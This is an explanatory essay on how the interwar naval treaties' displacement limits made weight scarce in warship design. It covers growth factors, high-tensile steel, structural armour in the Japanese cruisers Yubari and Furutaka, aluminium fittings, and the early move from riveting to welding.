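# Weight-saving shipbuilding technology under the interwar naval treaties, and how fast it weakened tonnage as a measure of fighting power

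## Why a displacement limit made weight the scarce resource

Between the two world wars, the leading naval powers signed treaties that limited their warships by tons of displacement. A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so a cap on displacement caps the weight of the whole ship, including its hull, engines, guns, armour, crew and stores. The treaties also capped the calibre of guns, but otherwise mostly left designers free to divide the weight as they liked. If a shipyard found a way to build the same hull 200 tons lighter, the navy could add 200 tons of armour and still comply.

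Before 1922, a navy that wanted more guns could order a bigger ship if someone would pay for it, though designers already worried about weight. In about 1928, an American writing for the U.S. Naval Institute on behalf of the bureau that designed the US Navy's ships said that money had once set the only limit on size, but that a treaty now limited cruisers and aircraft carriers. Designers now had to produce the best possible ship on 10,000 tons. That meant cutting the weight of everything that had no direct military use, without weakening the structure. The writer expected the savings to come from welding, aluminium alloys and higher steam pressure.

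### The limits

The earliest of these limits applied only to Germany. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) allowed it six old battleships in commission and limited the size of the ships that could replace them and its smaller vessels. A new "armoured ship" could displace at most 10,000 tons (Office of the Historian, *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the US State Department's annotated text). The German navy responded with the Deutschland class, the "pocket battleships".

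The Washington treaty of 1922 bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Its text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), limits each capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons and each other surface warship, except aircraft carriers, to 10,000 tons. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Naval Gazing, 2018) traces the 10,000-ton limit to an existing British cruiser class, the Hawkins, so it did not come from a study of what a good cruiser needed. Two further treaties, signed in London in 1930 and 1936, continued the system.

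| Treaty | Type of ship | Most tons per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 (Germany only) | Armoured ships | 10,000 |
| | Light cruisers | 6,000 |
| | Destroyers | 800 |
| | Torpedo boats | 200 |
| Washington, 1922 | Capital ships | 35,000 |
| | Aircraft carriers | 27,000 (33,000 for up to two per navy) |
| | Cruisers and other surface warships | 10,000 |
| London, 1930 | Destroyers | 1,500 for most of them |
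| | Submarines | 2,000 for most of them |
| London, 1936 | Capital ships | 35,000 (45,000 from June 1938) |
| | Aircraft carriers | 23,000 |

The treaties limited whole fleets as well as individual ships. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, with separate totals for carriers. It set no total for cruisers, so a navy could build as many as it could afford. The London treaty of 1930 set cruiser totals for the United States, Britain and Japan. According to a cable of April 1930 in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that the United States had come to the conference planning twenty-three 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns and would complete no more than fifteen before 1936.

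The 1936 treaty dropped the fleet totals but kept limits on individual ships. Article 4, as printed in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, kept the limit for capital ships at 35,000 tons. Stanley Goodall noted in his 1937 paper, *Uncontrolled weapons and warships of limited displacement*, that the limit for carriers fell from 27,000 tons to 23,000. The capital-ship limit rose in 1938, when the American, British and French naval authorities concluded that Japan, by then outside the treaties, was building beyond 35,000 tons.

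According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, all the Washington signatories decided to build cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit, and they found this harder than they had expected. One of these ships had a platform for an aircraft catapult, but its navy installed the catapult only once it was clear that the ship would stay within the limit.

### Standard displacement, and the fuel that did not count

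A ship's weight changes every day at sea as it uses up fuel and stores, so the signatories had to agree on a condition in which to weigh it. The Washington treaty used standard displacement, which was the weight of the ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition, provisions and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The treaty ton was the long ton of 2,240 lb (1,016 kg), so a 10,000-ton cruiser displaced 10,160 metric tons. The 1930 treaty (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) applied the same rules to all surface warships, and the 1936 treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) defined standard displacement in nearly the same words. The naval clauses of the Versailles treaty, by contrast, give Germany's limits in tons of "displacement" without defining the word.

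Naval Gazing attributes the exclusion of fuel from standard displacement to American geography. The obvious alternative was to weigh ships with some fraction of their fuel, water and ammunition aboard. Under that rule, American ships, which needed the range to cross the Pacific, would have had to give up guns and armour to carry more fuel, while Italian ships built for the Mediterranean would not. The compromise reduced this American disadvantage by counting a full load of ammunition but no oil, although no ship ever floated in that condition.

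*Les croiseurs lourds de la Royal Navy*, a French history of Britain's heavy cruisers, gives 3,200 tons of oil for the Kent class, the first British cruisers designed to the Washington limit. The oil did not count toward that limit, although it weighed nearly a third of the permitted displacement.

The rule also affected the choice of engines. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, an Admiralty engineering paper from the late 1920s, explains that a more efficient plant needs less steam for a given power, so its boilers and pipes can be smaller. But it also needs larger turbines and extra equipment to heat the feed water and air, which add weight. In a ship with no treaty limit, the designer could set this extra weight against the fuel saved. The treaty limit included machinery but excluded fuel, so saving fuel could not offset the added weight.

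Ships already complete when the 1922 treaty came into force kept the tonnage their own navies had given them under national rules of measurement. The 41,200 tons the treaty lists for the British battlecruiser Hood is therefore not strictly comparable with the 35,000 tons it allowed for a new battleship.

### Where 10,000 tons went

Designers track a ship's weight by weight group: hull, machinery, protection (armour), armament and equipment. In January 1923 the British naval architect Charles Lillicrap estimated the weight of each group for the cruiser design that became the Kent class, and *Les croiseurs lourds de la Royal Navy* reproduces his figures. The shares in the last column are calculated from them.

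| Weight group | Tons | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 5,300 | 54% |
| Machinery | 2,100 | 21% |
| Armament | 1,000 | 10% |
| Protection | 820 | 8% |
| Equipment | 675 | 7% |
| Total | 9,895 | 100% |

Hull and machinery took up three-quarters of a Kent-class cruiser's weight. Guns and armour together came to 1,820 tons, a payload share (armament plus protection, divided by standard displacement) of about 18 per cent. This left too little for adequate armour. The Admiralty reckoned that a cruiser needed a 150 mm side belt and a 63 mm deck to keep out the 8-inch shells that every rival cruiser would fire. The Kents had 25 mm on the side and were nicknamed "tin-clads".

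These are a designer's early estimates, taken from a secondary source, and the finished ships will have differed. Such estimates could be badly wrong. A new 8-inch gun turret for the later Norfolk class was meant to save weight at 168 tons, but it weighed 220 tons once installed. The headings also varied. According to the Admiralty paper, naval custom left the electric generators out of "machinery". The shares therefore show roughly how a cruiser's weight was divided, but they are too imprecise to distinguish between two similar ships.

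### The growth factor

Suppose the hull takes a fixed share *h* of the displacement *W*, and the machinery a fixed share *m*. What remains for the payload is

*P* = *W*(1 − *h* − *m*).

In this simple form, *P* also includes the equipment. Solving the same equation for *W* gives the size of ship that a given payload needs: *W* = *P* / (1 − *h* − *m*). Each extra ton of payload therefore adds 1 / (1 − *h* − *m*) tons to the ship if its speed and strength stay the same. This number is the growth factor.

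With *h* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.2, the growth factor is 2.5. One more ton of guns needs 0.6 tons of extra hull and machinery to carry and drive it. Those 0.6 tons need another 0.36 tons of hull and machinery, and so on, so the ship grows by 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 tons in total.

Working designers used numbers of this size. In 1937 another writer for the U.S. Naval Institute, who wanted shipyards to return to rivets for much of the hull, conceded that keeping a ship's military qualities unchanged might require increasing its displacement by "two to four times" the added hull weight, depending on the type of ship. In the model, these factors correspond to hull and machinery taking between half and three-quarters of the ship's displacement. Lillicrap's cruiser, at 75 per cent, is at the upper end. The writer gave no derivation, so the agreement shows little more than that the model is roughly right.

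The weak point of this estimate is its assumption of fixed shares. At a given speed, the power a ship needs rises more slowly than its weight (by an old rule of thumb, as the two-thirds power of displacement), so machinery should not grow in full proportion. Applying this to Lillicrap's figures lowers the factor from about 4.0 to 3.1. However, a bigger ship also has a bigger crew and more boats, cables and furniture, and if equipment grows in proportion as well, the factor rises to 5.4. For a 10,000-ton cruiser, these figures support only a range of about 3 to 5.5.

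### Two ways to spend a saved ton

The growth factor works in reverse when engineers save weight. Making the hull of Lillicrap's cruiser 5 per cent lighter, for example, would save 265 tons.

The navy can keep the ship the same size and use the 265 tons for payload, which raises the combined weight of armament and armour from 1,820 tons to 2,085, or by 15 per cent. If all of it goes into armour, the weight of armour rises by almost a third. Because the hull was much heavier than the payload, a small percentage cut in hull weight allowed a large percentage increase in payload.

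The navy can instead keep the payload and build a smaller ship. By the simple model, the same guns, armour and equipment now need a ship of about 8,945 tons, some 950 tons less than before. The first 265 tons come directly off the hull, and the rest follows because a lighter ship needs less hull and smaller engines.

Which of these was worth more depended on whether the treaty limited a fleet's total tonnage as well as each ship's. Between 1922 and 1930 cruisers had only a limit per ship, so the only benefit of building a smaller one was to save money. That was sometimes reason enough. Britain designed the cruiser York at 8,400 tons and expected to save £220,000, but York had six 8-inch guns where the Kents had eight, so she was a less heavily armed ship rather than the same ship made lighter. Once a fleet total applied, as it did to capital ships and carriers from 1922 and to cruisers from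 1930, a ton saved on one ship could go towards another. Ten cruisers of 9,895 tons use up 98,950 tons, and eleven of the lighter ones fit into the same total.

The U.S. Navy made this kind of calculation when planning its carriers. The treaty allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers, and two converted battlecruisers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, counted for 66,000 of them. According to the 1928 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy Department wanted to use the remainder for carriers about half the Saratoga's size. The remainder was enough for four ships of that size, but only two at the 27,000-ton limit.

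### Fighting power, and why a ship can seem to have more of it per ton

Fighting power here means armament, protection, speed and range taken together. Payload share measures only the first two, so a ship with a heavier payload is not necessarily stronger. A navy that used its 265 tons for bigger engines would get a faster cruiser with the same payload share as before.

No single number can measure all four, because how much of one is worth giving up for another depends on the war the navy expects to fight. In 1924 the Admiralty considered two successors to the Kents and chose the one that kept their general plan, with 960 tons of protection. The other had 110,000 horsepower and high speed, but it carried only 100 shells per gun, compared with the Kents' 130, and had no armour apart from 25 mm over some vital parts of the deck. It might well have been the better ship against an enemy it could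 outrun, but plainly not in a gunnery duel.

Enemy weapons also changed while the treaty limits stayed the same. Goodall, by then the Admiralty's chief ship designer, examined the published particulars of capital ships launched since 1915 and found that defence against torpedoes and destroyers had taken a steadily growing percentage of standard displacement. Aircraft had the same effect on capital ships and cruisers. The treaties limited ships and guns but not torpedoes, mines or aeroplanes. So some of the weight that engineers saved in these years only kept a ship as safe as its predecessor, and a count of guns per ton would not show that gain.

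If two navies each announce a 10,000-ton cruiser, and one ship has more guns than the other but the same speed and armour, the difference has three possible explanations, and more than one can apply.

The builders may have used better engineering to make a hull or engines that do the same work with less weight. Of the three possibilities, only this one counts as technical progress.

Ships that carried more guns on the same displacement may have given up something that the published figures do not show. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* calls this by far the most likely explanation. Given equally good design, it argues, the ship with more guns probably has less reliable machinery, or guns that load more slowly or elevate less. It accepts that special materials might account for small differences, but holds that cutting weight always carried a penalty somewhere. The paper is an engineering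 department's defence of its own heavy, dependable engines, but the Kents support its argument. To save weight, their designers put all eight boilers into two boiler rooms, so one hit could knock out half the ship's power, a weakness that no table of guns, speed and armour would show.

A ship may also weigh more than its navy admits. The treaty required each navy to report a new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught. Outsiders could check whether these figures were consistent with one another, but they could not check them against the ship itself. Naval Gazing names Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst offender. It guesses, in a comment below the article, that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting a false draught before the cheating became obvious. Navies could also interpret the treaty in their own favour. The Americans listed the Lexington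 and the Saratoga at 33,000 tons each, although the ships displaced 36,000, arguing that a 3,000-ton allowance for protecting old ships against air and submarine attack also covered the conversions. If the 30 per cent guess is roughly right, the hidden excess on a 10,000-ton cruiser could reach 3,000 tons, more than eleven times what a 5 per cent lighter hull would save.

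## Stronger steels and light alloys in place of mild steel

A designer who wanted a hull 5 per cent lighter would naturally start with the thickness of the plates. Shipyards built mostly in mild steel, which is cheap, soft and easy to punch and rivet. High-tensile steel bears more stress, so a thinner, lighter plate can carry the same load. Aluminium seemed to offer an even greater saving because it weighs about a third as much as steel. Both materials saved less weight than their strength alone would suggest, because a plate has to be stiff as well as strong.

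### How a hull bends in waves

A ship at sea bends like a beam whose supports keep moving. When the crest of a long wave passes under the middle of the ship, the water pushes the middle up and the heavy ends droop, which stretches the deck and compresses the bottom. Moments later, the crests are under the bow and stern and the middle sags, which compresses the deck and stretches the bottom. In a rough sea, this cycle repeats every few seconds.

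The deck and the bottom take most of the load because they are furthest from the middle of the hull's depth. A simple model ignores everything else. Let the deck and the bottom each have a cross-section of *A* square inches of steel, and let them lie *d* inches apart. Let *M* be the bending moment, which is the turning effect of the waves and the ship's own weight. The stress in the plates is then

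*σ* = *M* / (*A* × *d*).

The designer has little control over *M*, which grows with the ship's weight and length. A deeper hull increases *d* but needs more side plating. The remaining option is to use a stronger steel. If the new steel can safely bear a third more stress, *A* and the thickness of the plates can both fall by a quarter.

Stronger steel saves the most weight near the middle of the ship. Towards the bow and stern the bending dies away, and the scantlings (the thicknesses and dimensions of plates, frames and beams) depend instead on water pressure, the blast of the ship's own guns, the strain of dry-docking and an allowance for rust. Strong steel rusts about as fast as weak steel, so it saves little weight there.

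The saving on a whole hull was therefore much smaller than the saving on one plate. Lillicrap's hull weighed 5,300 tons. If bending determined the thickness of a quarter of it, or 1,325 tons, making that part a quarter thinner would save about 330 tons, or 6 per cent of the hull. The share determined by bending is a guess, and the saving changes in proportion to it, but a better steel alone could plausibly have saved this much.

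### What the stronger steels could bear

Engineers describe a steel's strength with two numbers. Tensile strength is the stress that tears a sample apart. Yield strength is the stress beyond which the sample stays stretched after the load comes off. A hull that yields is already damaged, so yield strength matters more when choosing plate thickness.

Britain's stronger steel, D quality, was developed in the early 1920s by the Scottish firm David Colville & Sons, which named it Ducol. The firm was improving on a high-tensile Admiralty steel from about 1900 that contained a little nickel. Most of Ducol's extra strength came from manganese. Japan used Ducol too, and a catalogue on cultural.jp of the papers of Yuzuru Hiraga, the Japanese navy's leading ship designer, lists a comparison of mild, high-tensile and Ducol steel prepared for him.

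In August 1941 a Canadian naval officer sent steel plate to a government laboratory and asked whether it was suitable for destroyers. The laboratory's report, the Canadian Bureau of Mines' *An Examination of Steel Ship-Plate for Destroyers* (1941), compares the plate with British-pattern and American specifications. For Japan, Taniyama's *DUCOL STEEL FOR BRIDE-BUILDING MATERIAL* (1929) gives measurements of the Ducol used in two bridges, the Eitai-bashi and the Kiyosu-bashi. The table converts all figures to pounds per square inch.

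| Steel | Tensile strength | Yield strength or elastic limit | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American medium (mild) | 60,000 | 37,000 | Specified minimum |
| Soft plate sent to the Canadian laboratory | 67,000 | 47,700 | Measured |
| D quality | 83,000–99,000 | 38,000 | Specified range and minimum |
| American high-tensile | 90,000 | 50,000 | Specified minimum |
| Japanese Ducol | 90,000–101,000 | 60,000 | Measured |

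D quality steel probably exceeded American mild steel in yield by more than the small margin the figures suggest, because its 17 tons per square inch (38,000 lb) was a test load at which the steel still had to behave elastically. Inspectors loaded a sample from 4 to 17 tons per square inch and measured how much of the stretch was permanent. A typical plate would therefore have yielded well above 17 tons. Taniyama's 60,000 lb for a steel of the same family fits this reading, although his steel was for bridges.

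The soft Canadian plate was ordinary low-carbon steel, yet it yielded at 47,700 lb, close to the American minimum for high-tensile plate. Some mild steel was therefore much stronger than its specification required. The Bureau of Mines also noted that thin plate is stronger per square inch than thick plate because the mill works it more. But a designer who had not tested every plate could count only on the specified minimum, where the high-tensile steels had their clearest advantage.

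Steelmakers could strengthen steel cheaply by adding carbon or manganese. More carbon raised the tensile strength but made the steel stretch less before it broke. Manganese above about 1 per cent raised the strength with little loss of ductility, and both Taniyama's Ducol (1.4 to 1.6 per cent manganese) and the American high-tensile grade relied on it. Taniyama preferred Ducol to nickel, silicon and carbon steels for bridges on both cost and quality. This is some evidence that stronger steel did not have to be expensive, though bridge builders did not face a navy's inspection rules.

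Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. The plate the Canadian officer sent failed the D specification, and the laboratory advised the navy to consider what mills could deliver. It suggested American high-tensile plate, assuming that American mills were already rolling it.

The other drawback was that these steels were made for riveting. 安藤 explains in *HT 52高張力鋼の熔接*, a post-war Japanese paper on welding high-strength steel, that nobody could fully weld structures of Ducol and similar steels without losing strength. When Japanese researchers set out in 1953 to develop a steel that would weld well, they aimed for a tensile strength of 52 to 60 kg per square millimetre (74,000 to 85,000 lb per square inch), noticeably below that of the 1929 Ducol.

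### Why a thin plate buckles before it breaks

Strong and weak steels stretch by almost the same amount under the same load. Engineers measure stiffness by the modulus of elasticity, *E*, which is the stress divided by the fraction of its length that the metal stretches, as long as it can still spring back. For steel *E* is about 30 million lb per square inch, and small additions of manganese or nickel hardly change it.

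Stiffness determines when a compressed plate buckles, or bows out sideways, as a plastic ruler does when someone presses its ends together. Take a long deck plate of thickness *t*, held along its edges by stiffeners that run fore and aft a distance *b* apart. Buckling starts at a stress of about

3.6 × *E* × (*t* / *b*)².

The buckling stress in this formula is proportional to the square of the plate's thickness, so a plate a quarter thinner buckles at little more than half the stress. It does not depend on the strength of the steel.

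Suppose a designer uses a half-inch deck plate of American medium steel, with stiffeners 24 inches apart, and allows stress up to half the yield strength. He then switches to American high-tensile steel and makes the plate just thick enough to carry the same load with the same margin.

| | Medium steel | High-tensile steel |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness (inches) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Weight (lb per square foot) | 20.4 | 15.1 |
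| Yield strength (lb per square inch) | 37,000 | 50,000 |
| Working stress (lb per square inch) | 18,500 | 25,000 |
| Buckling stress (lb per square inch) | 47,000 | 26,000 |

The high-tensile plate is 26 per cent lighter than the medium-steel plate and as safe in tension. In compression, the medium steel would yield before it buckled, but the high-tensile plate starts to buckle at 26,000 lb, only just above its working stress. The designer can therefore use the extra strength only during the half of the wave cycle when the plate is in tension.

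The usual remedy is to put the stiffeners closer together. With stiffeners 17 inches apart, the thin plate resists buckling up to about its yield strength. This spacing requires 40 per cent more stiffeners, and so more pieces to cut, fit and rivet. If each stiffener weighs 7 lb per foot, the saving falls from 5.3 lb per square foot to about 3.9, or 16 per cent of the deck's weight including the stiffeners.

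A wide plate buckles at roughly a quarter of the stress if its stiffeners run across the ship instead of along it, at the same spacing. Thin high-tensile plating therefore works best in a hull framed lengthwise.

The formula is only a guide. It treats the plate's edges as hinged, whereas real frames hold them more firmly. A plate also does not collapse as soon as it buckles, because the strips next to its stiffeners keep carrying load. However, no shipyard's plates were perfectly flat, and a plate with a slight bow gives way sooner.

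Even with closer stiffeners, a hull with a deck and bottom a quarter thinner bends about a third further on the same wave, whatever steel it is built from. Long propeller shafts and gun-control gear had to tolerate the extra movement.

### Armour as part of the hull: the Yubari

Another way to save weight was to make the armour part of the hull's structure. A traditional warship had a hull strong enough to carry all the bending by itself, and the armour hung on it, though made of thick, strong steel, added nothing to the ship's structural strength. Hiraga proposed to build the armour in and leave out the plating and girders that it made unnecessary.

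Japan's Naval General Staff approved an experimental light cruiser, the Yubari, in October 1921, a few months before the Washington treaty. The treaty therefore did not prompt the idea, though it made it more valuable. Kikuo Fujimoto designed the ship under Hiraga's direction to match, or nearly match, the speed, guns and range of Japan's standard 5,500-ton cruisers on less than 60 per cent of their displacement.

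According to Navypedia's *YUBARI light cruiser (1923)*, the ship's belt was 38 mm thick and nearly 60 metres long, and sat inside the hull, some distance behind the 19 mm side plating. The builders fastened it to the frames without a backing plate, and joined its upper edge to the 25 mm armoured deck and its lower edge to the double bottom. Belt, deck and bottom then formed one side of a strong box running along the middle of the ship, where a hull most needs strength.

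The hull's share of displacement fell from 38.3 per cent in the 5,500-ton cruisers to 31.2 per cent in the Yubari, while the share of protection rose from about 4 per cent to about 10. Together they took about 42 per cent of displacement in the older ships and 41 per cent in the new one, so Hiraga got far more armour from almost the same combined share. Only part of the seven-point fall in the hull's share was a saving, because plates that designers listed under protection now carried much of the load. After the Yubari, anyone comparing the weight groups of Japanese and foreign cruisers had to allow for armour that also served as hull structure.

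Structural armour only partly explains the Yubari's small size. She carried six 14 cm guns, one fewer than the older cruisers, but her broadside was no weaker because a better layout let every gun fire to either side. She also had four fewer torpedo tubes. According to Navypedia, she needed only about two-thirds of the older ships' power to reach 35 knots, which is consistent with the growth factor. The lighter hull accounts for part of this saving, but any navy could have rearranged the guns and fitted fewer torpedo tubes on a ship built of ordinary mild steel.

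She also came out 419 tons, or 13 per cent, overweight, displacing 3,560 tons instead of the planned 3,141. (These figures are usually given as normal load, which includes some fuel, although Navypedia calls the 3,141 tons "standard".) The cause of the excess weight remains unknown. She floated 0.34 metres deeper than planned, and on trials she reached 34.8 knots instead of 35.5, despite producing more power than designed. Her range at 14 knots was 3,310 nautical miles, against a planned 5,000.

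Seven percentage points of the Yubari's displacement come to between 220 and 250 tons, so her excess weight was greater than the most the lighter hull could have saved. Even at 3,560 tons she displaced only about 65 per cent as much as a 5,500-ton cruiser, so the experiment succeeded in part, though it saved considerably less weight than planned.

Later changes to the Yubari cancelled some of the remaining weight saving. The navy added ballast in 1924 to improve her stability. In 1934, after the top-heavy torpedo boat Tomozuru capsized in a storm, the navy removed the Yubari's mine-storage equipment, strengthened her hull girders and added more ballast.

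### What later cruisers took over

Hiraga and Fujimoto used the same structure in the two larger cruisers of the Furutaka class, and Navypedia describes the Yubari as a trial of features meant for them. But both cruisers were already under construction by the time anyone could weigh the Yubari. Shipyards laid down the Kako in November 1922 and the Furutaka in December, and the Yubari did not run her trials until July 1923.

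The Furutakas' upper deck did not have the step down towards the stern that many cruisers had. The main lengthwise members could therefore run unbroken from end to end, which made the hull lighter and stronger. The side and deck armour again formed part of the structure. The ships carried six guns of about 8 inches on an announced 7,100 tons.

This puzzled foreign observers. In April 1926, the Press Association cable *JAPANESE CRUISERS* relayed a London correspondent's report that Japan had "sprung a surprise on the naval world". The correspondent compared the Furutaka with Britain's new cruisers, which were 2,900 tons larger, and remarked that Japan had kept her design well hidden.

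Part of the explanation is that the ships weighed more than their designers had intended. As built, the Kako was over 900 tons above her design weight, about an eighth of the announced 7,100 tons, and sat more than a metre deeper in the water. This reduced her speed somewhat, left less of the armour belt above the surface, and meant the crew had to keep the lowest portholes closed at sea. An outsider who judged her armament against 7,100 tons would have overestimated Japanese engineering, even if nobody meant to deceive him.

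The idea worked, and other Japanese cruisers kept the bare-backed armour and the armoured deck as parts of the hull. However, it restricted the choice of armour. The best plate for breaking up a heavy shell that hit at close to a right angle was usually face-hardened, with a hard outer surface and a soft back. NavWeaps' *Column Header Definitions*, a guide to naval armour, explains that drilling or welding the hard face weakens the plate or lets it tear loose when a shell hits. Armour that is also structure therefore has to be homogeneous, with the same properties all the way through, as the Yubari's belt was. In battle, a shell that breaks a structural belt damages the ship's strength as well as her protection.

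The US Navy reached a similar result by building parts of the hull from armour steel. Special treatment steel, a tough nickel-chromium alloy, dated from about 1910. Before 1930 American designers laid it over nickel steel to make armoured decks. After 1930, according to NavWeaps, they used it "lavishly" for the hull amidships above the waterline, and as the foundation under heavier armour. These plates strengthened the ship's structure and also stopped splinters. Britain used D quality steel for both purposes, in plates up to 2 inches thick, and Italy used an equivalent steel. Both did so partly because D steel cost less than proper armour plate.

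Krupp sold a family of German armour steels under the name Wotan. German ships built after the First World War used the hard grade for most of their homogeneous armour. Krupp made a softer grade for the bulkheads that protect a ship against torpedoes, because designers wanted these to stretch under an explosion without snapping at their rivets or welds. In tests and in the Second World War, the soft grade proved no better than the hard one.

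Steel that has to stop shells also needs to stretch well before it breaks. A sample of American special treatment steel stretches by about 25 per cent before breaking, and one of hard Wotan by about 18. This difference had no noticeable effect against shells of up to 8 inches. But when NavWeaps scales up the shell and plate in proportion, to a shell almost 15 inches across, the minimum speed needed to penetrate falls by about 13 per cent for Wotan and only 1.4 per cent for special treatment steel. A navy that chose its steel on strength figures alone could have missed this effect.

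### Aluminium

Steel is about 2.9 times as dense as aluminium, so an aluminium part is 65 per cent lighter than a steel part of the same dimensions. The best light alloy of the 1920s, duralumin (aluminium with about 4 per cent copper and a little magnesium and manganese), was nearly as strong as mild steel. Its tensile strength was at least 50,000 lb per square inch and its yield strength at least 25,000.

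Aluminium also lacked stiffness. Its modulus of elasticity is 10 million lb per square inch, a third of steel's, and alloying does not change it. An aluminium copy of a steel beam therefore bends three times as far under the same load. American engineers in the late 1920s tried to save about 60 per cent of a part's weight while keeping the original margin of safety. They moved the metal to where it best resisted bending and added bracing.

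When aluminium has to match the stiffness of steel, the weight it saves depends on the part. The stiffness of a flat panel rises with the cube of its thickness, so an aluminium panel needs to be only 44 per cent thicker than a steel one to be as stiff, and it weighs half as much. A ship's deck and bottom are a fixed distance apart, so only their cross-section can change. They would need three times the cross-section in aluminium to match the stiffness of steel, and would weigh slightly more.

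If a designer accepted a more flexible ship, duralumin plating could be designed for strength alone. Based on minimum yield strengths, it would weigh about half as much as medium steel, but the hull would bend about twice as far. That might have been tolerable in a small craft. The loss of stiffness explains why aluminium went first into doors, lockers and partitions, where stiffness was easy to restore and bending did not endanger the ship.

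The treaty pushed the US Navy to reconsider aluminium after years of scepticism. By about 1928 its technical bureaus had records of some seventy casting alloys and had settled on three, along with three metals in sheet or bar form.

| Alloy | Tensile strength (lb per square inch) | Typical approved uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cast, with copper and manganese | 19,000 | Junction boxes, electrical parts of fire-control systems |
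| Cast, with 5 per cent silicon | 17,000 | Ventilation covers, porthole frames well above the waterline, bedplates for pumps and motors |
| Cast, with copper, heat-treated | 28,000 | Ammunition-hoist fittings, ladder treads, hand wheels |
| Duralumin | 50,000 or more in sheet | Furniture frames, cabinets, shelving, minor structure |
| Aluminium-manganese sheet | 16,000–33,000 | Partitions, interior doors, bins, motor-boat canopies |
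| Commercially pure aluminium | Lower than the manganese alloy | Cooking utensils |

The silicon alloys, known in Europe as silumin, flowed easily into thin and complicated moulds and resisted sea water well. But they were not strong, and the Navy had already dropped a version with 13 per cent silicon because its properties varied too much between castings. The most common American casting alloy, which the car industry used, contained 8 per cent copper. It was unsuitable for use at sea because it corroded quickly in salt water and broke after stretching by only 1 or 2 per cent.

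The Navy approved aluminium only where a failure would not endanger the ship or injure anyone, and barred it wherever the hull's strength or watertightness might depend on it.

Corrosion was the main reason. Salt water had destroyed the older alloys so fast that they were practically useless on a warship, and the newer ones resisted it better but still corroded. The damage began as small deposits of grey powder that an untrained eye would miss. In duralumin, corrosion could also spread between the crystals of the metal, making the part brittle while the surface still looked sound. An inspector might therefore miss it, whereas he could see rust on a steel frame and measure how much metal was left.

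Contact with other materials made the corrosion worse. In sea water, aluminium forms a kind of battery with any copper, brass or bronze it touches, and the aluminium dissolves. Warships had many brass and bronze fittings. Steel caused much less trouble, especially if galvanised, but damp wood was almost certain to start corrosion, as the Navy had learned from its boat canopies. The rules required paint or marine glue between aluminium and whatever it touched, and steel bolts in holes packed with bitumen or red-lead putty to keep water out.

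Duralumin's other weakness was its joints. The alloy gets its strength from heat treatment, which welding undoes around the joint. The yard would then have to treat the whole part again, which is feasible for a bracket but not for a deck. Nobody could satisfactorily weld aluminium to steel. Riveting was complicated too, because duralumin rivets had to go in within an hour of heat treatment, before they hardened.

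Protecting the metal added considerably to its cost. Every surface needed several coats of varnish or bituminous paint, and since no coating lasted, crews had to keep inspecting and repainting. British aircraft makers protected duralumin with an electrically formed layer of oxide, but American naval engineers thought this far too expensive for general use on ships. The manganese alloy had replaced duralumin in boat canopies partly because it was considerably cheaper, but also because it came in larger sheets and resisted salt water better.

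Lillicrap's estimate for his cruiser included 675 tons of equipment. If a navy could have made half of that in aluminium, at a saving of 60 per cent, it would have saved about 200 tons, or 2 per cent of the ship's displacement. The true saving must have been smaller, because much of the equipment was items such as anchors and cables that nobody would make in aluminium, although partitions and doors, which belonged to the hull group, would have saved some more weight. Even 100 tons would have increased the 820 tons of armour by an eighth without changing the ship's structure.

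The American engineers who drew up these rules expected some of the fittings to fail in service, and planned to study the failures before allowing aluminium anywhere more important.

Brown points out in *EARLY WELDING FOR THE ROYAL NAVY* that D quality steel and aluminium, the two materials British designers turned to for lighter ships in the 1920s, were almost impossible to weld at the time. Yards that used them had to keep riveting. Riveted plates normally have to overlap or share a backing strip, so the hull has a double thickness of metal at every such seam.

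## Electric welding in place of rivets

Welding saved weight by eliminating the overlapping seams of a riveted hull, along with other metal that riveting required. In the one careful trial of the period, it made a small warship's structure about 10 per cent lighter. It also caused problems that riveted ships had never had, and these were worst in the high-tensile steels that designers most wanted to use.

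### From a riveted joint to a welded one

To rivet two hull plates together, workmen lapped the edge of one over the other, or set them edge to edge and laid a strip of plate, called a strap, across the gap. They punched matching rows of holes and bolted the plates tightly together. Then they replaced the bolts one at a time with red-hot rivets, hammering the end of each so it could not pull back through. Each rivet shortened as it cooled, clamping the plates together. A caulker then hammered down the exposed edge of the plate to keep water out.

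Plates that met at a right angle, such as a bulkhead and a deck, did not overlap, so the yard had to rivet each plate to one leg of an angle bar, an L-shaped length of steel. Stiffeners also needed an extra leg that lay flat against the plating to take the rivets. This leg added little stiffness because the plating beside it already provided the same stiffening.

A welder instead sets the two edges close together and strikes an electric arc between the steel and a metal rod called an electrode. The arc melts the tip of the rod and the edges of the plates, and the molten metal sets as one piece. A coating on the rod turns to gas and slag, which keep air away from the hot weld. Welding removes the need for the overlap, the strap and the rivet heads. It also removes the need for the angle bar and the stiffener's extra leg, since the welder can join the edge of a bulkhead or stiffener directly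 to the plate.

A half-inch plate 24 feet long and 6 feet wide, with three lengthwise stiffeners weighing 7 lb per foot, illustrates where riveting adds weight. The riveted version might need a 4¼-inch overlap along one side and a 9½-inch strap at one end, which are reasonable sizes for double rows of ¾-inch rivets.

| Part | Riveted (lb) | Welded (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Overlap along one side | 170 | 0 |
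| Strap at one end | 100 | 0 |
| Three stiffeners | 505 | 340 |
| Rivet heads, or added weld metal | 55 | 15 |
| Total | 3,770 | 3,295 |

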